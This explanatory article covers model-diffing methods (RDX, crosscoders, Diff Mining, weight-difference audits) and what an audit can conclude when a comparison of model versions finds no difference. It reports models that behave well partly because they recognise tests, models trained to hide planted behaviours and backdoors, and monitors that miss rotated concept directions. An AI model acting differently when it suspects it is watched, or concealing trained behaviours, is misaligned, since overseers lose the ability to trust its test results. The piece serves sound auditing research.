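A researcher can compare two models that have no common coordinates by checking which inputs each places close together. If A's activations for two photographs are near each other and B's are far apart, the models differ, whatever their widths and directions. CKA also starts from how each model relates pairs of inputs, but it averages over all of them. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces RDX, a method that instead looks for the particular inputs on which two models disagree. RDX doesn't require training a dictionary, and it produces small sets of images that only one of the models groups together.

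### From neighbour ranks to picture grids

The researcher runs the same inputs through both models and measures the distance between every pair of activations within each model. RDX then replaces the distances with ranks: an input's nearest neighbour has rank 1, the next nearest rank 2, and so on. Ranks cover the same range in both models even if one model's activations are much larger.

Let r_A be the rank of one input among another's neighbours in model A, and r_B the same rank in model B. The difference for that pair is:

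g = tanh(γ (r_A − r_B) / min(r_A, r_B))

A negative g means that the inputs are closer in A. The tanh function keeps g between −1 and 1, and γ, which was 0.05 or 0.1 in the experiments, sets how quickly g reaches those limits. A final step turns g into an affinity, exp(−5g), which is high for pairs that only A places close together. With γ at 0.1, the numbers work out as follows:

| Rank in A | Rank in B | Difference divided by smaller rank | g | Affinity |
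|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | −100 | −1.00 | 148 |
| 500 | 600 | −0.2 | −0.02 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

The first two rows are an example from the paper. The rank changes by 100 in both, but in the first row, two inputs that are nearest neighbours in A have a hundred others between them in B. In the second row, the inputs are far apart in both models, so the change hardly matters.

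Spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, then divides the inputs into groups with high affinity inside each group. The researchers ask for one more group than they need and discard the one with the lowest average affinity, which should hold the inputs that both models arrange alike. For each remaining group, they show a grid of nine images containing the image with the strongest affinity to its neighbours and those neighbours. To find inputs that B groups together and A does not, they have to run the method again with the models swapped.

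### Two checkpoints that looked the same

For a first test, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, saving it at 94% accuracy and again at 98%. A useful comparison of the two versions should show which digits the earlier one confuses.

Standard concept extraction did not show this. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which splits activations into a few concepts with non-negative strengths, gave almost the same image grids for both checkpoints. So did k-means, which groups inputs around central points. A sparse autoencoder did worse, because its grids looked less mixed for the 94% checkpoint than for the 98% one, so a reader could have mistaken the 94% checkpoint for the better model.

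RDX found oddly written 3s, 5s and 8s that the earlier checkpoint placed together and the later one separated. In the reverse comparison, it found difficult 3s and 5s that only the later checkpoint grouped correctly, but no 8s. To check the absence of 8s, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each checkpoint's activations. The two classifiers agreed on 98% of the 8s but only 95% of the 3s and 95% of the 5s, which supports the RDX result.

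### What the strongest examples leave out

The grids from NMF and the sparse autoencoder failed partly because each showed only the images on which a concept was strongest. Suppose both checkpoints have a concept for the digit 5 that activates at strength 10 on clearly written 5s. On untidy 3s, it activates at strength 4 in the earlier checkpoint and at strength 1 in the later one. The nine strongest images are clear 5s in both checkpoints, so the grids match and omit the 3s that reveal the difference.

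Kondapaneni and colleagues found this pattern in the NMF concepts. Both checkpoints had a concept that peaked on 5s, but the later checkpoint's was less active on 3s and 8s. They also point out that a model represents most images with several concepts. For example, one ordinary-looking 5 was a weighted mixture of two concepts, one whose grid showed strange 5s and 8s and another whose grid showed normal 8s, so nobody could have predicted that image from the two grids.

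This matters for language models too, because researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active. Two models might each have a latent that is most active on news stories about censors, while only model A's is also weakly active when a user asks about the protest. The top passages would be the same, so a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the latents are equivalent. Reading some passages from the middle and bottom of the activation range would help reveal the difference.

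### Tests with known differences

The researchers next created pairs of models with known differences. In five comparisons, they changed how a network learned handwritten digits. For example, one network learned to give 3s and 5s the same label. Another gave upside-down digits their usual labels, while its counterpart gave them new ones. RDX's grids showed the expected mixing of digits. In the digit comparisons that the paper illustrates, at most two of the six grids from NMF or k-means were related to the known difference.

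Five further comparisons come closer to the case where only one model has a concept. A network scored photographs of birds on 112 human-defined concepts, such as a spotted wing or a yellow back, and the researchers used the list of scores as its representation. They then deleted one score and compared the shortened list with the full one. Birds with spotted wings formed their own groups in the full representation but were mixed with unspotted birds when the spotted-wing score was deleted. NMF's grids for the two versions were indistinguishable and unrelated to spots.

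The yellow-back score had separated birds with yellow heads and black backs from birds with black heads and yellow backs. Without that score, the shortened representation grouped them together.

These results are good, but the problem was easy. The two bird representations were identical except for the deleted score, so no other difference could appear in the grids. The researchers also knew which difference to look for.

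The paper also reports a binary success rate, the share of image pairs within a grid that are closer together in the model the grid describes than in the other model. Random pairs would score about 0.5. RDX scored higher than the other methods in every comparison, but the paper gives exact figures for only one, between the network that merged 3s and 5s and an unmodified one. In that comparison, two versions of RDX, one using ranks and one using rescaled distances, scored between 0.80 and 0.88.

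When the researchers measured success by rescaled distances instead of ranks, one version scored 0.95 and 0.97 in the two directions, while the other fell to 0.63 and 0.81. The text implies that the lower scores belong to the rank version, which the main experiments use, but according to the column labels they belong to the other version.

RDX's lead on this measure is weak evidence because the measure counts pairs that are closer in A than in B, which are the pairs RDX searches for. The other methods describe one model at a time and do not look for such pairs. The researchers also chose γ by trying several values on one comparison from each group and keeping the best-scoring one. They treat the measure as a rough guide. In the comparison with printed figures, both versions scored above 0.8 by ranks. Yet when describing the unmodified network, the rank version devoted all three grids to cleanly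 grouped 3s, while the other version devoted only one.

### Differences nobody had planted

Kondapaneni and colleagues also compared the vision model DINOv2 with its predecessor, DINO. On photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and for gibbons with white fur on the face. Several of DINO's own groups instead reflected the setting, such as animals behind fencing or pictures taken through glass. Linear classifiers trained on the two models' activations were 91.8% accurate for DINO and 92.1% for DINOv2, so accuracy alone would have suggested little difference between the models.

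The other pair was CLIP, the caption-trained vision model, and a version fine-tuned on nature photographs from the website iNaturalist. The fine-tuned model grouped images of four maple species mostly by species. Four of its five grids each contained a single species, and seven of the nine images in the fifth were of one species. Three of CLIP's five grids were thoroughly mixed. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 75.2% to 79.6%.

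Only some of these groups seemed to affect classification. For a group of young, bushy trees near rocks and water, mostly silver maples, the classifier on the fine-tuned model got eight of nine images right and the one on CLIP got four. For two groups of autumn leaves, both classifiers did reasonably well, although only the fine-tuned model grouped the leaves by species.

Fine-tuning CLIP lowered its accuracy on photographs of crows and ravens only slightly, from 79.0% to 78.7%. RDX still found that only the original CLIP had a group of bird footprints in mud, sand and snow.

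### Extracting concepts first and matching them later

In an earlier paper, *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, the same researchers extracted concepts from each model separately. They cut photographs of one class into patches and split each model's activations into ten concepts. A linear regression then predicted the strength of each concept in one model from all the activations of the other. The correlation between predicted and actual strengths measured how well the second model represented the concept.

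One test used two networks trained to recognise birds. For the first network, a pink square was added to 70% of the pictures of one duck, the common eider, so the square helped to identify that species. For the second, it was added to half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help to identify any of them. The first network had a concept for the square, but predictions of that concept from the second network's activations had a correlation of about zero with it. The correlations were high for two of the first network's other concepts, so the method had isolated the planted difference.

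In ordinary models, a low correlation is harder to interpret. The second model may lack the concept, or it may hold it in a form that linear regression cannot recover. The extraction may also have been less accurate for one model than the other, which the researchers acknowledge could explain some of their scores. As a control, they predicted each model's concepts from its own activations. If this also fails for a concept, the low correlation is little evidence about the other model. If it succeeds, the regression can recover the concept from the model it came from, but the other model may still hold it in a form the regression cannot recover.

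Matching two separately learned dictionaries entry by entry is even riskier. Both models may represent roundness, but if one dictionary divides it into circles and ovals and the other divides it differently, each entry has only a partial match. Random variation between training runs causes further mismatches. RDX avoids these mismatches because it compares the models before forming any groups.

The earlier method, however, has a good way to deal with misleading top examples. Two concepts can share the same strongest images and be unrelated on all the others, so the researchers also show the images for which the prediction was much too high or much too low. For instance, one ResNet-50 concept was strongest on hands lifting barbells. A small vision transformer's predictions were too high for pictures dominated by weight plates and too low for pictures of people, which suggests that the transformer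 represented gym equipment but not the act of lifting.

The researchers also replaced the actual strengths of a concept with the predicted ones and ran the rest of the first model. For concepts that mattered little to the model's decisions, bad predictions had no effect on the output. Unlike RDX, this test helps separate mismatches worth investigating from the rest.

### Absent, or only less prominent?

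A group can appear only in A even when B has the same concept, if B gives the concept's direction so little weight that other concepts determine which inputs are neighbours. RDX therefore has an optional first step that trains a linear map on one model's activations to maximize their CKA with the other's. In the comparisons the paper illustrates, the researchers applied the map to the model that seemed to lack the group. Any group that still appears only in A after this step is more likely to reflect something B cannot represent.

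When they did this for the maples, CLIP's group of trees in autumn colours disappeared. The fine-tuned model could represent autumn colours but did not normally arrange the images by them. The alignment had removed a real difference in what the two models emphasise, and a reviewer may care about that kind of change.

Alignment could also hide a missing concept, as the learned maps used for subtraction can. If B lacks the censorship rule, the map could stretch B's direction for the protest as a topic until B groups the protest questions as tightly as A does. The researchers also note that different maps can fit equally well and lead to different grids. Running the comparison both with and without alignment, as they did, is safer.

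### Which inputs the researcher chooses

Even without alignment, RDX can detect a concept only if it changes which inputs are neighbours. Questions about the protest all concern the same event, so both models probably place them close together. If A's rule adds the same direction to all of them, the distances among them stay the same and their ranks barely change, so RDX would miss the rule. Questions on several censored topics would be a better test, because A might group Tiananmen with Taiwan and Hong Kong while B keeps the topics apart.

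This method can also miss rare concepts. The table of distances grows with the square of the number of inputs, and the largest experiments used 5,000 images. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 inputs would usually be absent from a random sample of that size. Even if it were present, it might not get its own group, because there are only three or five groups and spectral clustering tends not to form very small ones.

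RDX could also produce false differences, because the researcher fixes the number of groups in advance. If the two models were identical, every affinity would be 1 and any division into groups would be arbitrary. The binary success rate would reveal this, because no pair of inputs would be closer in one model than in the other. False differences would be harder to detect between two models that differ only in their random starting weights. With γ at 0.1, a neighbour that drops from rank 1 to rank 21 already gives a g of −0.96, although a shift of 20 places among thousands of similar images could easily be chance. Such shifts go in both directions and may not add up to consistent groups, but Kondapaneni and colleagues do not report either of these comparisons.

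Nearly all the evidence comes from images. *How BiomedCLIP Builds Its Understanding of Chest X-Rays, Layer by Layer*, a later application, compares successive layers of a single medical model on 2,500 X-rays. The calculation would also work on a language model's activations, but the researcher would have to choose which token represents each text. A reader would also need much longer to see what nine conversations have in common than what nine photographs do.

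## What can an audit conclude when a comparison finds no difference?

When a comparison finds no difference, the strength of that evidence depends on the method's recall, the share of real differences it would have found. Nobody has a list of the real differences in a new model, so an auditor has to estimate recall from tests on other models, and that estimate can be too high.

### What auditors may infer from a match

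Suppose a developer updates a chat assistant, and a comparison of the old and new versions finds nothing worrying. The developer may conclude that the new version is safe because the old one passed its safety tests, and so skip testing the new one as thoroughly. If the comparison missed a rule that only the new version has, the skipped tests may be the ones that would have exposed it. Missing a difference matters much less if the developer repeats every test anyway.

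Even when a comparison correctly finds no difference, it can't show more than the old tests did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, and it paused access while it built new evaluations.

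An auditor may also conclude that a probe or monitor built on the old model will work on the new one. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a concept's strength along its old direction exceeds 0.9. If fine-tuning has rotated that direction to a cosine similarity of 0.8, a concept at full strength now registers as only 0.8, and the monitor raises no alarm, just as it would if the concept were absent. A successful stitch between the models wouldn't rule this out, because stitching can join models that respond to different features. Running the probe on labelled examples in the new model is a more direct check, but it doesn't cover harmful concepts that nobody has built a probe for.

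Finally, an auditor who finds some differences may assume the list is complete. A real difference could be missing because the dictionary has no latent for it, or because its latent looks shared or ranks too low for anyone to read. In the comparison of Gemma's base and chat versions, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that two other kinds of sparse autoencoder found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did. An auditor with only the crosscoder's list could not have told that other methods would find more.

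### How much a clean result lowers the risk

Suppose there is a 10% chance, before the comparison, that the new model has a harmful concept that the old one lacks. Out of 1,000 such comparisons, 100 involve a harmful concept. A method with a recall of 0.3 finds 30 of these and misses 70. If it never raises a false alarm, 970 comparisons find nothing, and in 70 of those the new model has a harmful concept. Finding nothing therefore lowers the chance of a harmful concept only from 10% to 7.2%.

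With a recall of 0.9, the method misses 10, so 910 comparisons find nothing and the remaining chance is 1.1%. In general, if p is the chance beforehand and r is the recall, the chance after finding nothing is:

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

The assumption about false alarms matters. If the method with a recall of 0.3 also raised a false alarm in 30% of the harmless cases, only 630 of the 900 would come out clean. With the 70 missed harmful cases, there would be 700 clean results. The chance of harm after a clean result would then be 70 in 700, or 10%, the same as before the comparison.

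This formula should use the recall of the whole audit. The dictionary has to learn the concept, the label or ranking has to flag it, the filter has to keep it, and a reviewer has to understand it. If each step keeps 80% of the real differences that reach it, the audit finds only 41% of them, and the 10% chance falls to 6.2%. The number of planted concepts a dictionary recovers measures only the first step.

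### What developers have used model diffing for

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a September 2025 report on how the model was tested, describes in detail a safety assessment that used model diffing. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot saved during the model's later training. They then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model, looking for latents whose average activation changed most on each of several sets of prompts.

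On tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several of the latents whose activations increased the most concerned fake or fictional content. In one of these tests, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. They suspected the model had become better at recognising tests.

They checked this by steering against those latents, and against other directions related to tests or fiction. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong on 100 of the tempting scenarios, and said in over 80% of them that it suspected a test. With some of these directions suppressed, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random latents by the same amount led to no misbehaviour. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without steering.

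Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that its alignment had also really improved. It called the work an initial effort and recommended making such audits standard in safety testing before release. The dependence on recognising tests matters when someone infers that a new model is safe because an earlier one passed. If two versions pass the same test, but only the newer one recognises it as a test, the newer version's pass is weaker evidence about how it will behave in real use.

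The researchers also relied on finding no difference when they decided to use the autoencoder on other snapshots. They first checked that its reconstruction error and number of active latents stayed stable. This stability supports using the autoencoder for common concepts. But an autoencoder trained on an earlier snapshot might have no latent for a concept that first appeared late in training, and if the concept were rare, missing it would hardly change the average error. The diff was therefore better suited to finding old concepts with new uses than to finding new concepts.

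For the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic staff examined the ten latents that had increased the most between several snapshots. On tests in which a user asks for help with deception, two of the ten were latents that respond to prompt injection, or text that tries to override a model's instructions. The model may have learned to decline such requests by treating them like injected commands. Storytelling latents increased in several of the misbehaviour tests, possibly because the model was treating the scenarios as fiction, but the card describes the significance of these trends as unclear.

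In a comparison described in the same card, staff tracked a hand-picked set of latents on some of the text produced during reinforcement learning and saw no substantial increase in those for deception or awareness of being tested. This is reassuring about the concepts they tracked, on that text. The card also reports that the released model mentioned being tested somewhat more often than a snapshot shared earlier with the UK AI Security Institute. The two results don't conflict, because they come from different snapshots and prompts, but they show how narrow a finding of "no increase" can be.

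Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 again includes a section on white-box model diffing. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists monitoring of internal activations but no section on diffing. That card describes Mythos 5 as roughly comparable in alignment to the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, based on behavioural tests. The Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 cards also used behavioural tests, with diffing as a supplement.

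### Measuring recall with planted differences

To measure recall, researchers can fine-tune a model to have known behaviours, give it to an auditor who hasn't been told what they are, and count how many the auditor finds. The result depends heavily on how the researchers plant the behaviours and what they count as finding one. In Kumar's backdoor test, for example, no method could have scored above 25% recall.

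In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models, which had learned false facts, harmful advice, a secret word or a liking for cats. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then converted these averages into related words and used them to steer the models.

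An agent based on GPT-5 received the results and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Identified at least the broad aim (score of 2 or more) | Also gave specific details (score of 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
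| Activation differences alone | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences clearly helped. But the top row gives two very different estimates of recall, 0.91 and 0.30. If the risk was 10% before the audit, a clean result lowers it to 1.0% with the first estimate but only to 7.2% with the second. The lower estimate of recall is the safer choice when the broad topic sounds harmless but the details are dangerous.

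Minder and colleagues also explain why even these figures may be too high for real models. Narrow fine-tuning uses texts that all concern one subject, so the model can lower its training loss by learning a constant bias towards that subject, which then also appears on unrelated text. Removing this bias made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning text. It also made two of the three models tested this way better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the bias was a form of overfitting.

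Averaging makes this kind of change easy to find. A lean of strength 0.5 on every input contributes 0.5 to the average difference, while the censorship rule from the earlier CKA example, active at strength 5 on one input in a thousand, contributes only 0.005. A method's success on the first kind of change is therefore weak evidence that it would find the second.

Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace, but the traces of narrow training were strong enough to detect even when the difference between the models also included all of the chat training. The agent did about as well as before when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the original base model.

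Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. With one unrelated text for every text about the false fact, no agent reached an average score above 2. Part of this drop isn't a failure of the method, because some of the models also learned the false facts less well. This happened with Llama 3.2 1B, which lost its traces with only one unrelated text for every ten about the false fact. A better test would keep the planted behaviour strong while removing the constant bias. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without losing the behaviour.

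A method's recall is also uncertain when it has been tested on only a few models. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten of its test models, but a method with a true recall of 0.74 would do that about one time in twenty. At that recall, a clean result would lower the probability of a difference from the original 10% to 2.8%. This figure also assumes that the differences in the ten test models resemble the ones an auditor is worried about.

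### Comparing outputs or weights

Some methods avoid the problems of a shared dictionary or a learned map because they don't use the activations of the models being compared. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two that need only the models' answers in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. In one, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and the method groups similar descriptions and summarises each group in a sentence. In the other, a third model reads all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder applied to the third model's activations is used to find latents that are active more often on one compared model's answers than on the other's.

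The researchers used 1,000 real user prompts to produce the statements and 500 others to test them. They measured how often a statement applied (its frequency) and how often it then identified the right model (its accuracy). Both methods detected that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice. One statement about this had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. With fewer prompts, or prompts on other topics, the methods could easily have missed the behaviour.

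Neither method found the planted difference in a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman. Both correctly listed side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The researchers found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its answers to the prompts used. They suggest that a method with access to the model's internals might have found it.

Kempf and colleagues point out that they score only the differences a method reports, so their scores don't measure how many it missed. They also say that researchers have not tested these methods enough for auditors to rely on them alone. The methods can still be useful for a first look. They revealed undocumented changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, including an increase in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%.

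For each position in a sample of text, *Diff Mining* subtracts the old model's next-token scores from the new model's and keeps the 100 tokens that rose the most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. About 1,000 texts with 30 positions each are usually enough. The two models must use the same tokens, so the method works mainly for related models.

Its hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 hidden behaviours. Researchers had taught the model false beliefs about what reward models, the systems that score answers during training, prefer, and then trained it to conceal them. One pass over ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 behaviours, such as "chocolate" for the belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them.

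With a recall of one third, a clean result would lower a 10% risk only to 6.9%. That recall may be an overestimate, because the researchers knew the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. They counted "tech" and "math" as matches, although an auditor would learn little from either word. The results also depended on the sample of text. Colour words, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish, ranked highest only when the text was multilingual. A clean result on English web text would therefore be weak evidence about how the model behaves in other languages.

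*Diff Mining* was also better than average activation differences at identifying a false fact about baking cakes, regardless of the proportion of unrelated text in the fine-tuning data. That comparison covers only one planted subject in a small Qwen model, so it doesn't establish a general ranking of the two methods.

The weights themselves are another possible basis for comparison. If every weight in two models is the same, the models are the same, and no choice of prompts can change that. But fine-tuning often changes most of the weights slightly, and the auditor still has to work out what the changes do. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the old weights from the new ones and breaks each resulting matrix into simple parts:

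ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction, v, and pushes the output along one direction, u, with a strength s. The method keeps only the strongest part, on the assumption that the planted behaviour is concentrated there.

The paper tests this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to confess. The method did substantially better than earlier ones on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but stayed close to the baseline on those that had learned it from transcripts. The same audit tool can therefore have high or low recall, depending on how the model learned the behaviour. A second method in the paper, which amplifies differences between the two models' token scores, matched the weight method without access to the weights.

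| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of answers | Harmful advice in Qwen | Found, with 100% accuracy and 3.4% frequency |
| Descriptions of answers | Assumed gender of the user in Gemma | Missed |
| *Diff Mining* | 52 hidden beliefs in Llama | Related tokens for at least a third |
| Strongest part of the weight change | AuditBench, trained on documents | Substantially better than earlier methods |
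| Strongest part of the weight change | AuditBench, trained on transcripts | Close to the baseline |

These results show that avoiding a shared dictionary doesn't prevent false equivalences. They come from different tests, so they don't show which method is best. All of the misses occurred in tests with known answers, so the harm that a false equivalence could do in a real audit has been inferred rather than observed.

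### Checks that make a clean result worth more

An auditor gets the most relevant estimate of a method's recall by planting differences in a copy of the model under audit. The planted behaviours should resemble the ones the auditor fears, including in how rarely they appear, and the auditor should report recall separately for each kind. If a method finds nine out of ten behaviours that affect every answer but only three out of ten that affect one answer in a thousand, an auditor looking for a rare censorship rule should use a recall of 0.3.

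Training with several random seeds helps detect differences that a method finds in only some runs, as happened with the narrower political topics in the dedicated feature crosscoder. It doesn't help with differences that the method never finds.

The unexplained error can show whether much is still missing. An auditor who finds nothing in the dictionary can repeat the substitution experiment from the Gemma comparison, using the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If that part changes the old model's behaviour substantially, the dictionary has not accounted for the difference. Reading the inputs with the largest errors is also useful, because an average can hide a large error on a few inputs.

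A second method helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two methods with recalls of 0.3 and 0.5 miss differences independently, they both miss 35% of them, and a 10% risk that a difference exists falls to 3.7% when neither method finds one. *Diff Mining* and a dictionary trained on activation differences would be a sensible pair. The dictionary could pick up an assumption that the model never expresses, while *Diff Mining* doesn't need a latent for every change.

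The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many differences are missing from both. Suppose one method finds 20 real differences and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second method found 10 of the first method's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all real differences, so its 15 findings imply a total of about 30. Together the lists contain 25, which leaves about five that neither method found. This estimate is too low if both methods tend to miss the same differences, as they might with rare ones.

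Comparing a model with a copy of itself shows how many false differences to expect. Reducing that number can indirectly raise recall, because reviewers with limited time can then examine more of the real differences. According to a post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations to interpret, and many latents concern things like syntax that don't matter for safety.

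Causal tests such as steering need a control, like the random latents that Anthropic suppressed in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor using these tests can also wrongly conclude that two networks are equivalent by dropping every finding that has no effect on one set of prompts. In Anthropic's experiments, suppressing the directions related to tests and fiction led to some misbehaviour in the tempting scenarios but none in a separate test about financial crimes. An auditor who had used only the financial test might have dismissed a difference that affected behaviour in the tempting scenarios.
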